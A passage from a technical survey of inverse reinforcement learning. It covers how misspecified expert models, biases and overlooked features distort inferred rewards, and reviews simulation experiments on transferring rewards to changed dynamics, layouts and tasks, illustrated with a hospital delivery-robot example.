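The transfer results so far mostly assume that the analyst knows how the expert's choices depend on the reward. If that assumption is wrong, IRL fits the expert's behaviour by adjusting only the reward, so the inferred reward represents other influences on that behaviour as preferences.

### How a rule turns into a weight

Suppose nurses in the old hospital banned the robot from wet floor whenever frail patients were walking in the corridors. The ban applied to 89% of trips in task A and 58% in task B, but the logs don't mention it. The robot's true weights were 1 for each minute and 0.2 for each wet metre, so it took the dry route on only 8% of trips without a ban in A and 5% in B. Overall, it took the dry route on 90% of trips in A and 60% in B. These are the same figures that gave inferred weights of about 0.65 for minutes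 and 0.60 for wet metres.

The new building has no frail patients. Under the true weights, the short route there is equivalent to 5 + 10 × 0.2 = 7 minutes and the dry route to 12. A planner with the inferred weights takes the dry route and wastes the equivalent of five minutes on every trip. The inferred weights fit both sets of logs perfectly, so the hospital gets no warning, and logs of more trips in the same two buildings wouldn't reveal the problem. Records from a third building might, because a single pair of weights would probably not fit all three.

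A false belief can have the same effect as a ban. If the robot's map wrongly showed the short route in A as taking nine minutes instead of six, an optimal robot would take the dry route as long as the penalty for each wet metre was equivalent to at least an eighth of a minute of travel. An analyst who uses the real travel times would infer a penalty of at least half a minute per wet metre.

Short planning can cause the same error. If the wet stretch comes first and the robot plans only three minutes ahead, it counts the eight wet metres but not the four minutes it would save by crossing them. So it takes the dry route however small the penalty is, and the analyst again infers a penalty of at least half a minute per wet metre.

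Inattention, by contrast, usually makes the inferred weight too small. If a porter steered the robot by hand and never thought about noise, the robot would have passed sleeping patients about as often as it avoided them, and IRL would infer a weight near zero for noise.

### Which mistakes IRL can tolerate

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how wrong the assumed model of the expert can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Skalse and Abate measure errors on the same 0-to-1 scale as in their transfer theorems. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart on this scale, so an inferred reward with an error of 0.5 is no better than one picked at random.

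| What the analyst gets wrong | Worst-case error in the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| The temperature of a soft-optimal expert | None |
| Treating an imperfect expert as optimal | No useful guarantee |
| The discount factor | About 0.5, however small the mistake |
| The dynamics | About 0.5, however small the mistake |
| The expert's action probabilities | Close to 1, however small the mistake |

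A wrong temperature is harmless because it multiplies every weight by the same number. The soft-optimal model with the ordinary value function tolerates even more error if the analyst needs only the best policy in the source task. Skalse and Abate proved that the expert then needs only to try every action sometimes and choose the best ones most often. These results apply to the source task, however, and even a correct model of the expert leaves some ambiguity when the task changes.

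The figure of 0.5 for a wrong discount factor follows from potential shaping. Suppose the old robot discounted at 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.95. In the charging-point example, a change to the reward that had no effect at 0.9 reversed the best action at 0.95. Larger changes of this kind can produce two rewards that rank policies in nearly opposite orders at 0.95. The old robot would leave the same logs with either reward, so the analyst would infer the same reward in both cases. If the two true rewards are 1 apart, no inferred reward can be less than 0.5 from both. The argument for the dynamics is similar but uses S′-redistribution. Mistakes about the discount factor are easy to make because, as Skalse and Abate note, published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely.

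The result about action probabilities comes from experts whose choices hardly depend on the reward. With very small weights, the robot chooses almost at random, and reversing the sign of every weight barely changes its behaviour. Requiring the reward to have some minimum size doesn't solve this, because a constant or a shaping term can make the reward large without affecting any choice.

Like the transfer theorems, these results describe worst cases, and restricting the reward to the hospital's two weights can reduce the error. Suppose the analyst assumed no discounting, but the robot discounted by 1% a minute and the wet stretch came in the first minute of each short route. The correct weights would then be 0.68 and 0.59 instead of the analyst's 0.65 and 0.60, but the planner would choose the same route in the new building with either pair.

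However, the restriction did not address the nurses' ban, because the ban depends on who is in the corridor, and no combination of minutes and wet metres can represent that.

### Known and unknown biases

An analyst who knows how the expert departs from good planning can allow for it when inferring the reward. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulated decision-makers to test how much this helps. It created them by changing one part at a time of the calculation that finds an optimal policy. For example, changing the transition probabilities produced optimism or an illusion of control, and changing the discounting produced short-sightedness.

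When the analyst knew the exact bias, biased behaviour often revealed more about the reward than perfect behaviour did. In 20 small random MDPs with 64 possible rewards, this was true of every bias except loss aversion, at one or more strengths.

In a driving simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic with one of four possible rewards. Chan and colleagues measured how well an analyst could infer the reward using log loss, which is 0 if the analyst is certain of the right reward and 1.39 if the analyst gives all four equal probability. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the log loss was 1.38, so the analyst learned almost nothing. When the driver planned three steps ahead, it fell to 0.69. The far-sighted driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards, but the short-sighted one went off the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed.

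When the analyst did not know about decision-makers' biases and treated them as merely soft-optimal, the results could be worse than if the analyst had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. For example, a short-sighted decision-maker on a grid goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond its planning horizon, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

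Assuming the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, often worked much better than assuming a soft-optimal expert. This is compatible with the theorem that even a tiny error in the discount factor removes any useful guarantee, because the theorem concerns the worst case among all rewards, while Chan and colleagues averaged over a short list of possible rewards. They also measured how well the analyst recovered the reward, not the transfer loss in a changed task.

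The hospital would still have to find out which bias its expert had, and it couldn't do that from behaviour alone. A planner that maximises a reward acts exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that if a learner infers the reward and the bias together from one set of data and prefers simple explanations, it will always face degenerate solutions like this. Outside knowledge, such as the settings of the old robot's planner, would rule many of them out.

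### How far ahead the expert planned

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that deliberately assuming the wrong planning horizon can help. When there are few demonstrations, using a discount factor lower than the expert's often produces a policy closer to the expert's than using the correct one does.

Their explanation is that a long horizon makes overfitting easier. Let $\gamma_0$ be the expert's discount factor, γ the one used for both the inference and the new policy, *N* the number of recorded state-action pairs, and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost is at most

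$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

where $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term comes from having too little data, and it grows with γ. The second comes from planning over too short a horizon, and it disappears when γ equals $\gamma_0$. The best choice may therefore lie in between.

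The bound is too loose for the hospital to choose γ with it. With $\gamma_0$ at 0.99 and γ at 0.9, the second term alone is 90$R_{\max}$, while the highest possible value is 100$R_{\max}$. The claim that $|\Pi_\gamma|$ grows with γ also assumes that all the candidate rewards agree on which action has the highest immediate reward in each state, which the analyst can't check. Without this assumption, any policy can be optimal at any discount factor, since a reward could give 1 for following that policy. But the first term would still grow with γ because of the factor $(1-\gamma)^2$.

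The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues tested linear programming and maximum-entropy IRL on four kinds of grid task, with a true discount factor of 0.99, and counted the states where the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. The best discount factor (γ) was below 0.99 for every task and every amount of data. With limited data, the number of errors usually fell as γ rose to its best value, then climbed steeply.

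An analyst can find a good γ without knowing the true one. Xu and colleagues tried 20 values, fitted a reward to 80% of the data with each, and kept the value whose reward best predicted the other 20%. The resulting policies were almost as good as those from the γ they chose by checking against the expert's whole policy.

However, they compared the policies in the environment where the expert had acted, and a short horizon could be a drawback elsewhere. If γ is 0, the reward function has to make each of the expert's actions the best one on immediate reward alone. Like the centroid, such a function would lead a planner to repeat the old turns in a new building wherever it could. A γ between 0 and the true value may have some of the same effect. A hospital that plans to reuse the reward function should therefore test its choice of γ on records from a second building, if it has them, instead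 of on held-out trips from the first.

### Features the demonstrator overlooked

Inattention is hard to detect because it looks the same as indifference. If a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee passes a laptop at varying distances, the distance may not matter to them, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, gave each feature *i* its own level of attention $\beta_i$, so that the probability of a demonstration ξ is

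$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i w_i \phi_i(\xi)\right)$$

The demonstrations depend only on the product $\beta_i w_i$. If $\beta_i$ is close to zero, every value of $w_i$ fits them equally well.

In their method, the robot looks for features that may have been neglected and asks about them:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares that variation with simulated demonstrators who did or didn't optimise the feature, and finds the set of neglected features that best explains the pattern.
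3. It names those features to the person, for instance with "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations.
4. It fits one reward to all the demonstrations, assuming low attention to the named features in the old ones and high attention in the new ones.

Merker and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where a robot arm carried a cup across a table. The ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two of the four features. With up to five more demonstrations, the method recovered the reward faster than one that asked about features at random. When the researchers added four irrelevant features, such as the distance to a fork, they first used a language model to filter them out.

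They then tested the questions on 12 people using a real robot arm. Each person gave new demonstrations in three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot attempt the task, and after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. They took the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest and measured the change in their true reward, as a fraction of the range of possible rewards.

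| Condition | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the named-feature condition improved the reward, and its advantage over the other two conditions was statistically significant. The differences in workload and preference were not statistically significant.

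The improvement was small and depended on the different attention levels in step 4. Without those levels, the named-feature condition also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied them in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. They argue that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because the robot can only assume that people attended to a feature if it asked them to. Participants' reports support this. Most people in the named-feature condition said they had concentrated on that feature, whereas those who watched the robot often misjudged what it had got wrong.

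The study with people also left out the hardest parts of the problem. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test detection. The participants knew from the start that all four features mattered, so it also didn't test whether questions can distinguish inattention from indifference.

Using the method for reuse also requires someone who can answer the robot's questions. The porter who steered the old robot may have left, although other staff could answer for the hospital. The robot can ask only about features on its list, so it would not have discovered the frail patients unless someone had included them there.

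### Weights without reasons

Even a correctly inferred weight shows only how much something counts, not why. De Font-Reaulx (2025) bases an argument on this in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. An IRL system that sees her at the clinic may assign a positive reward to being vaccinated. It would then have no basis for predicting that she would take other precautions against flu or skip a vaccine that didn't work.

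The argument extends beyond this one mistake, because people care about far more than their behaviour reveals. Most people have never had to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, but anyone can predict it from their wish to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx calls predicting such preferences the value generalisation problem. Data about other people can help with music recommendations, but not with situations that have no precedent. A system acting in new situations must therefore infer some values from others, which requires knowing which things people want for the sake of something else.

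De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for this. If an outcome *o* matters partly because it affects the chance of a consequence *x*, its value is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \left[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)\right]\left[V(x) - V(\text{not } x)\right]$$

where *r(o)* is the value of *o* for its own sake. Suppose the hospital minds wet floor only because of skids. If each wet metre adds 0.1% to the chance of a skid, and a skid is as bad as 900 minutes of delay, a wet metre is as bad as 0.9 minutes. With that weight, the short route in the new building costs 14 and the dry route 12. If the new floor is non-slip and the chance is ten times smaller, a wet metre is as bad as only 0.09 minutes and the short route costs 5.9. Knowing the reason also gives the hospital a way to set a penalty for steep ramps, which the old robot never encountered.

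Supporters of IRL can reply that they don't have to put the reward on wet metres. They could put it on skids and let the dynamics determine how likely a skid is on each floor. The planner would then correct for the new building automatically. De Font-Reaulx partly agrees, since reinforcement learning already has models of how one thing leads to another, and proposes building these into IRL so that it can represent a hierarchy of values. The disagreement is then mostly about which features people choose.

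Richer features would have solved the problem of the nurses' ban. If the logs had recorded when frail patients were in the corridors, the analyst could have looked at the other trips separately. On those, the robot went dry 8% of the time in A and 5% in B, which gives the true weights of 1 and 0.2.

But someone has to think of the feature and record it, and it must be distinguishable from the others in the data. If every wet metre in the old buildings carried the same risk of a skid, a penalty on wet metres and a penalty on skids would explain the behaviour equally well. To tell them apart, the hospital would need to get records from a building with a different floor or ask the people who set the old priorities.

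Knowing the reason can also raise a question that data can't answer. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person who smokes only because they wrongly believe it is harmless. Should an AI system help them smoke, or do what they would want if they knew the facts? The hospital would face the same choice if the nurses had banned the robot from wet floors because they overestimated the risk of a skid.

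## Simulation experiments in which the dynamics change

The theory doesn't show how often a real method returns a reward that works in a changed task. Simulations can test this, and most of them follow the same steps:

1. Write a reward and train a simulated expert on it in the source task.
2. Infer a reward from the expert's demonstrations.
3. Change the dynamics, then train a new policy on the inferred reward without any new demonstrations.
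4. Score the new policy by the reward written in step 1.

This score is hard to interpret without two others. The first is the score of a policy trained in the target task on the true reward, which shows how well an agent could have done there. The second is the score of the expert's old policy copied unchanged into the target task, which shows how well the agent could have done without inferring any reward. This kind of copying is called behavioural cloning. If the inferred reward doesn't lead to a higher score than cloning, the hospital gained nothing by inferring it instead of copying the old robot's turns.

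The experimenters design both the reward and the expert. This expert usually follows the soft-optimal rule that the inference method assumes, obeys no unrecorded bans, and has the same priorities everywhere. These experiments therefore measure how much of the transfer problem remains when the analyst understands the expert correctly, and the results would probably be worse with a human expert. The most carefully controlled experiments have only 20 to 128 states, so that the experimenters can calculate the best policy for comparison.

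### Mazes and ants

Fu and colleagues designed two tests of adversarial IRL that later researchers reused. In the shifting maze, an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal, passing it on the left in the source task and on the right in the target task. In the disabled-ant test, a simulated four-legged robot learns to run forwards. The experimenters then shrink two of its legs and make the joints in them about 150 times harder to move, so it needs a different gait.

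Arnob (2020) reports in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Fu and colleagues succeeded in these tests only with a reward that depended on the state alone. When the reward could also depend on the action, the learned policy imitated the expert better in the source task, but the reward failed after the dynamics changed. This fits the theory, since a state-only reward leaves less room for shaping terms.

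Fu and colleagues had trained the policy only on moves it had just made (on-policy learning). Arnob repeated both tests with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also learns from stored moves made by earlier versions of the policy, so it needs fewer trials. With a state-only reward inferred from 50 expert trajectories, the agent solved the new maze, but its performance varied greatly between runs. The disabled ant did not learn to run again.

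Arnob suggested that the ant's altered proportions might have made the task easier for Fu and colleagues. But SAC could train the disabled ant when it had the true reward, reaching an average score of 1,089, so the body alone doesn't explain the failure. (The healthy ant scored 2,430, so even a perfect reward would look like a failure if the experimenter compared the disabled ant with the healthy one.)

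The inferred reward function may not be the only cause of the variation in performance. Arnob started the transfer runs from the policy trained in the source task, and that policy explored little. In the maze, performance varied less when Arnob built the policy from eight component policies, or started each run from a state that a trained agent had reached. Neither change altered the reward function, so at least some of the variation came from the retraining.

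Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, helped to separate these causes by training a new agent from scratch on the inferred reward in the source task before changing anything, since a reward that fails there is unlikely to work elsewhere. They argued that adversarial methods often produce such rewards, because the reward changes along with the policy during training and only guides that policy's next update. In their tests on the source tasks, adversarial IRL performed poorly even after extensive tuning. Their own method adjusts a state-only reward until a policy fully trained on it visits each state about as often as the expert does. They report that it can transfer behaviour to changed dynamics.

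Ni and colleagues, like Arnob, had rebuilt adversarial IRL with SAC. Zhang and colleagues argue that this change causes the problem. They inferred the reward with either SAC or an on-policy algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then retrained with either one. They tested all four combinations on five pairs of tasks: three pairs of mazes, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long. They compared the results with those of a copied policy, a random policy, another off-policy IRL method, and SAC trained on the true reward.

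Inferring the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC performed nearly as well as the policy trained on the true reward in all five pairs of mazes. Using PPO for both steps also worked well in the simplest pair. Rewards inferred with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm was used for retraining. When PPO inferred the reward and SAC retrained the policy, results in the same target maze were nearly the same whether the reward came from a simple source maze or a more complicated one.

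Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by the way off-policy algorithms correct for old data. Such an algorithm may multiply each stored move's effect by the ratio of the current policy's probability of making it to the old policy's. This ratio averages 1, but its variance grows as the policies diverge:

$$\text{Var}(\rho) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^2}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} - 1$$

If a robot now takes the ramp 90% of the time and the stored moves come from a policy that took it 50% of the time, the importance ratio (the new policy's probability of a move divided by the old policy's) has a variance of 0.64. If the old policy took the ramp only 10% of the time, the variance is about 7.1. Zhang and colleagues argue that this noise prevents the learner from separating the reward from the shaping term. However, the SAC update that Arnob describes doesn't contain this ratio, so the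 explanation is less convincing than the result.

The result shows that a failed transfer test is weak evidence that the reward was impossible to identify, because the same kind of reward, inferred from the same kind of demonstrations, transferred with one algorithm and not with another. The result gives less support to Zhang and colleagues' broader claim that the conditions for transfer nearly always hold in large environments. Five pairs of tasks are a small sample, and a state-only reward can express both objectives tested, reaching a goal and running forwards. The tests didn't include anything like a penalty for sharp braking.

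### Experts in different winds

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their theorem that a reward inferred from two experts transfers better when the experts' dynamics differ more. They used a grid of 36 squares with four moves, on which wind can push the agent one extra square. One expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. They set the probability of a push to 1%, 10%, 50% or 100% for both winds. The experts' dynamics are almost identical at 1% and differ for every move at 100%.

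They gave a reward of 1 or −1 to ten random combinations of square and move, and repeated the experiment with ten such reward functions. They then inferred a reward function from 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 demonstrations by each expert and tested it in two new tasks. One had a constant south wind, and the other had no wind but rotated controls, so that "right" moved the agent down and "up" moved it right.

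As the theorem predicts, stronger winds gave better transfer to both tasks, with a larger effect when the controls were rotated. More demonstrations also brought the inferred reward closer to the true one. The experiment therefore supports using the theorem to choose between pairs of sources.

However, the method needed a lot of data for a small problem. Each demonstration was 100 moves long, so the largest data set contained 100 million moves per expert, for a reward with only 144 entries. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to overfitting and suggest using fewer weights.

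Their set-up may also have made the problem harder than necessary. The learner started from a random reward, with almost no limit on the size of its entries. If the demonstrations didn't determine some part of the reward, that part would tend to keep its random starting value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found that when the two experts' dynamics were similar, the result depended heavily on the starting reward. Starting from a reward of zero, or limiting the size of the reward as their single-expert theorem requires, would probably avoid some of this loss.

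### Choosing where to watch the expert

A learner may need fewer demonstrations if it can choose the dynamics under which the expert acts. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) have the learner search for environments where its current reward estimate is expected to perform worst. According to Villin and colleagues, this produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than choosing environments at random. The drawback is the amount of computation, since choosing from 100 environments in the fiftieth round means solving on the order of 5,000 MDPs.

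Villin and colleagues' newer method picks the most informative dynamics in each round. It reuses policies the learner has already computed, so the choice doesn't require solving extra MDPs. They compared it with environment design and several other methods on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. The true reward was a separate number for each of the 100 combinations of state and action.

In each of 20 runs, the learner had ten source dynamics and could observe 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each. Villin and colleagues built different kinds of sets of source dynamics. In a uniformly diverse set, a reward learned under one of the dynamics transfers about equally poorly to all the others. In an arbitrarily diverse set, some dynamics are close to each other and others are isolated.

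They then tested each method on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table gives the worst transfer loss among the 1,000, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the runs.

| Method | Uniformly diverse sources | Arbitrarily diverse sources |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, most informative dynamics from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, most informative dynamics after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
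| Reward, all ten dynamics in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one fixed dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one fixed dynamics | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Copied policy, one fixed dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Single imitating policy, several dynamics (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |

A reward learned under one fixed dynamics did worse than plain copying in both columns, at 18.18 against 15.05 and 24.36 against 20.01. These gaps are much larger than the standard errors, which are at most 0.18. The usual argument that a reward transfers better than a policy therefore did not hold here, even though the expert was ideal and the learner knew exactly how the expert made its choices.

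The lift example suggests that this happens because a copied policy ignores the change in dynamics, whereas a planner with a badly inferred reward responds to it. The planner may then take a detour to collect a deposit that made sense only in the old building. More demonstrations under the same dynamics wouldn't remove such deposits, and in Villin and colleagues' experiments, the methods that used one fixed dynamics stopped improving.

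This was a hard test for a single source. The reward had a separate number for every state and action, so it could include shaping terms. The new dynamics were also random, whereas the guarantee for a single source applies only to targets that resemble it. A reward with two weights, reused in a similar building, could do much better. When Villin and colleagues used source sets in which a reward learned under any one of the dynamics transfers perfectly to the others, all the methods, including copying, performed about equally well on those dynamics.

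In the uniformly diverse sets, simply rotating through all ten dynamics during learning reduced the loss from 18.18 to 3.15. Most of this gain seems to come from the variety of the demonstrations, not from inferring a reward. RIME, which learns one policy meant to work under many dynamics, had a loss of 4.91 without inferring a reward that a planner could reuse. The best reward-learning method had a loss about 40% lower than RIME's.

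In the arbitrarily diverse sets, rotating through the ten dynamics gave a loss of 19.59, barely better than copying a policy from one of them, and RIME did worse than copying. Choosing the most informative dynamics reduced the loss to 12.63, 37% lower than copying. This learner concentrated on the most isolated dynamics and on several that transferred well to the rest of the set. In the uniformly diverse sets, where no source stood out, it visited the dynamics almost as evenly as rotation would have.

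The angles between the sources didn't predict which sets would transfer better. For two experts, a larger second-smallest principal angle gives a stronger guarantee. Villin and colleagues aimed for 45° between every pair in the uniformly diverse sets, but the average was about 2°, compared with 33° in the arbitrarily diverse sets. Every method still did worse on the arbitrarily diverse sets. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a small angle means that some change to the reward is almost undetectable in both members of a pair, but a third source may still reveal it. A hospital with records from many buildings should therefore assess them together instead of two at a time.

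The losses are also small in absolute terms. An entry of 18.18 means a loss of 0.18 over 100 steps. Villin and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the sum of their squares was at most 1. At that limit, an agent acting at random would collect roughly 9 per episode, so a loss of 0.18 is about 2% of that. The table is useful for ranking the methods, but it doesn't show that choosing the wrong one would lose much reward.

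The exact measure of information the learner used made little difference. The measure in Villin and colleagues' main formula covers only the change to the reward about which a new demonstration would add most. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, it gave a loss of 15.23, while two measures that cover every possible change gave 12.63 and 12.40. When the learner chose all its sources before seeing any demonstrations, the best of the three measures gave a loss of 12.64. Choosing sources this way would suit a hospital that has to plan its recordings in advance.

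But choosing in advance did worse than rotating through the sources in Villin and colleagues' other experiment, which used 100 mazes on a grid of 49 squares, with rewards for waiting in any of three goal squares. The mazes ranged from nearly empty to very convoluted, and in about a third of them no goal was reachable. Choosing the most informative maze in each round reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100. With a warm-up that used a third of the demonstrations, the method needed about 60 to catch up.

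The learner often chose mazes that the expert couldn't solve. In an open maze where walls block every goal, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach. That rules out a reward with hidden bonuses on those squares. An expert heading straight for a goal provides less evidence about the squares it never visits.

Villin and colleagues scored the learner on the same 100 mazes it chose from, so the scores don't measure transfer to unfamiliar dynamics as those in the table do. The learner still had to generalise a good deal, because the score was its worst loss across all 100 mazes, and after 20 demonstrations it had seen the expert in at most 20 of them.

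### Two ways to use a reward in a sepsis simulator

In the wind and maze experiments, the learner knows the target dynamics or can simulate them. Hao and colleagues instead gave the learner recorded data from the target task, generated with a simulator of patients with sepsis. The simulator has 128 states and eight actions, one for each combination of three treatments that a doctor can give or withhold. Hao and colleagues used the original dynamics for the source task, then changed the dynamics, discount factor and temperature for the target task.

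The learner had 2,500 episodes from a soft-optimal expert in the source task and 25,000 from the target task, each 20 steps long. Hao and colleagues compared the sequential method with the coupled one, which estimates the source reward and the target values together. They also tried a version of the coupled method that starts from the sequential solution and learns a correction to it. The table shows averages over ten data sets, with ten training runs on each, at a target temperature of 0.05.

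| Measure | Sequential | Coupled | Coupled, as a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer loss | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Squared error in the target state values | 83.38 | 6.74 | 6.42 |
| Squared error in the source reward | 5.63 | 4.76 | 18.62 |

The coupled method reduced the error in the estimated values by 92% but the transfer loss by less than 2%. The pattern was similar at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 0.2, for example, the transfer loss fell from 0.0595 to 0.0570, while the error in the estimated values fell from 72.77 to 6.33.

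The two measures can differ this much because a policy depends on how the actions in a state compare. If an estimate is ten points too high for every treatment, the predicted outcome is wrong but the choice of treatment is the same. Hao and colleagues found that differences in the chosen policy accounted for almost none of the error in the state values under any of the three methods. Coupling would therefore be much more useful to a hospital for predicting how well patients will do than for choosing their treatment.

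The experiment also doesn't show that reusing the reward was worthwhile, because Hao and colleagues didn't compare it with copying the policy. In Villin and colleagues' random MDPs, copying beat using a reward inferred from a single source, and the sepsis learner also had only one source.

The correction version had the same transfer loss as the fully coupled one, but the error in its inferred reward was almost four times as large. All three methods start with a fixed reward for giving no treatment and measure the other rewards relative to it, so an error in the estimated value of no treatment spreads to every other action. A hospital could use either coupled version to obtain a policy. But if it compared the inferred reward with the one its engineers had written, the correction version could show differences caused only by estimation error.

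## Simulation experiments in which the layout, objects or goals change

If the layout, the objects or the goal changes, a planner can use the old reward only if it can map the new states to features that both tasks share. The hospital's engineers already have such a mapping, with minutes and wet metres as the features, but simulated robots usually don't come with such features. For example, the state of a simulated four-legged ant consists of 27 numbers about its joints and movement, while that of a simulated two-legged cheetah has 17, so a planner can't apply a reward learned on the ant's numbers to the cheetah.

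The mapping is also a new source of error. If a sensor in the new building misclassifies polished floor as wet, the robot will take needless detours even if the hospital inferred the reward weights perfectly.

### Sharing components of a reward

In early work from 2013, Tanwani and Billard learned a new expert's reward from fewer demonstrations by starting the search from rewards they had already learned, according to Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton's *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). However, the experts all performed the same task in different ways.

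Mendez and colleagues extended the idea to tasks with different rewards. They wrote the weights for task *t* as

$$\theta^{(t)} = L\,s^{(t)}$$

The columns of *L* are reward components that all the tasks share, and $s^{(t)}$ gives the weight of each component in task *t*. Suppose every earlier hospital robot that avoided wet floor avoided ramps twice as strongly. One component can then combine both penalties, so a new robot's first few trips past puddles also provide an estimate of its penalty for ramps. If the new robot climbs ramps easily, the estimate will be wrong. This is negative transfer, where knowledge from other tasks makes the result worse than learning from the new task alone.

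Researchers tested a method that shares reward components between tasks, using 100 tasks in a grid of 1,024 squares with coloured objects. For each task, they chose two to four colours and set random rewards for being near objects of those colours. The learner received 32 short demonstrations per task, and the researchers moved the objects before testing its policy. Once the learner had trained on enough tasks, the method produced more accurate rewards and better policies than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applied to each task separately.

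Some of the earliest rewards became less accurate, a case of negative transfer, because the components kept changing as new tasks arrived while the amounts for old tasks stayed fixed. Recomputing the old amounts reduced the problem without any new demonstrations. In another test, the learner used a learned mapping between features to share components between grids with different sizes and numbers of colours, which also made the rewards more accurate.

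Mendez and colleagues gave the learner its features, such as the distance to the nearest red object, whereas the agent in *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) learns them. It first practises several tasks with known rewards in one environment and finds features whose weighted sums reproduce all those rewards. It then watches an expert pursue a new goal and infers the expert's weights while adjusting its predictions of future features.

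In one test, the agent practised collecting one kind of fruit at a time, then watched an expert that preferred red fruit 80% of the time and orange fruit 20%. After 100 demonstrations, it predicted the expert's reward better than the comparison methods did after 1,000. But even after 10,000 demonstrations, its policy earned a reward of 25, compared with the expert's 40. The method also requires someone to design practice tasks that cover what the expert might care about.

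Both methods need demonstrations of the new task. They take the terms of the reward from the old tasks and use the new demonstrations to determine each term's weight.

Data from other agents can also fill gaps in one agent's demonstrations. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) study many agents that act in the same environment with different rewards, and assume that a few shared patterns account for all the agents' choices. Suppose there is one pattern, and one robot's log-odds of taking the dry route are 1 at the first junction and 2 at the second. If another robot's log-odds are 0.5 at the first junction, the learner predicts log-odds of 1 at the second, which means taking the dry route 73% of the time, even if that robot has never been there.

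The learner then converts the patterns into rewards and uses them to predict how each agent would act under new dynamics. In the experiments, this gave a lower transfer loss than the baselines. With 128 agents, it was up to 13 times faster than treating each agent separately, because the learner does the slow calculation once per pattern instead of once per agent. But the agents who visit a state must differ enough to reveal all the patterns there. Tran and colleagues also note that shared reward components don't guarantee that the choices will follow only a few patterns, because choices depend non-linearly on rewards.

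### Rewards on abstract states

A learner can sometimes do without demonstrations from the target task. In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) observe that a simulated ant with two disabled legs moves its legs differently depending on which two are disabled, but its torso moves forward in much the same way. A reward that depends on the torso's motion should therefore work whichever legs are disabled.

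Their method, TraIRL, learns such a reward from two or more source tasks:

1. An encoder compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers, called the abstract state. For the ant, it turns 27 numbers into 16. All the source tasks share the encoder, but each has its own decoder, which tries to rebuild the original state. Together they form a variational autoencoder.
2. A discriminator learns to separate the expert's abstract states from the learner's. The encoder is trained along with it, so the abstract states keep information that distinguishes good behaviour from bad.
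3. A separate, smaller network learns a reward for each abstract state, giving more reward to states that the discriminator finds typical of the expert.
4. The learner improves its policy in each source task using this reward, and steps 1 to 4 repeat.
5. In the target task, the learner keeps the encoder and the reward fixed and trains a new policy from scratch.

Gui and Doshi compared TraIRL with three methods. AIRL-ME extends adversarial IRL to several environments, RIME imitates experts from several environments with a single policy, and I2L handles differing dynamics by imitating the states an expert visits. The main tests used 50 demonstrations from each source task. The table shows the average true reward in the target task.

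| Source tasks | Target task | AIRL-ME | RIME | I2L | TraIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetahs with the front or rear leg disabled | Cheetah with both legs working | 3,726 | 4,061 | 4,513 | 5,835 | 6,420 |
| Ants with two different pairs of legs disabled | Ant with another pair disabled | 2,098 | 2,191 | 2,585 | 2,918 | 3,369 |
| Robot feeding a person who is still or has tremors | Robot scratching a person's itch | −17.3 | −11.6 | −10.1 | −3.8 | −1.2 |
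| Eight versions of feeding and scratching | Giving a drink, average of four versions | 11.5 | 17.6 | 22.0 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
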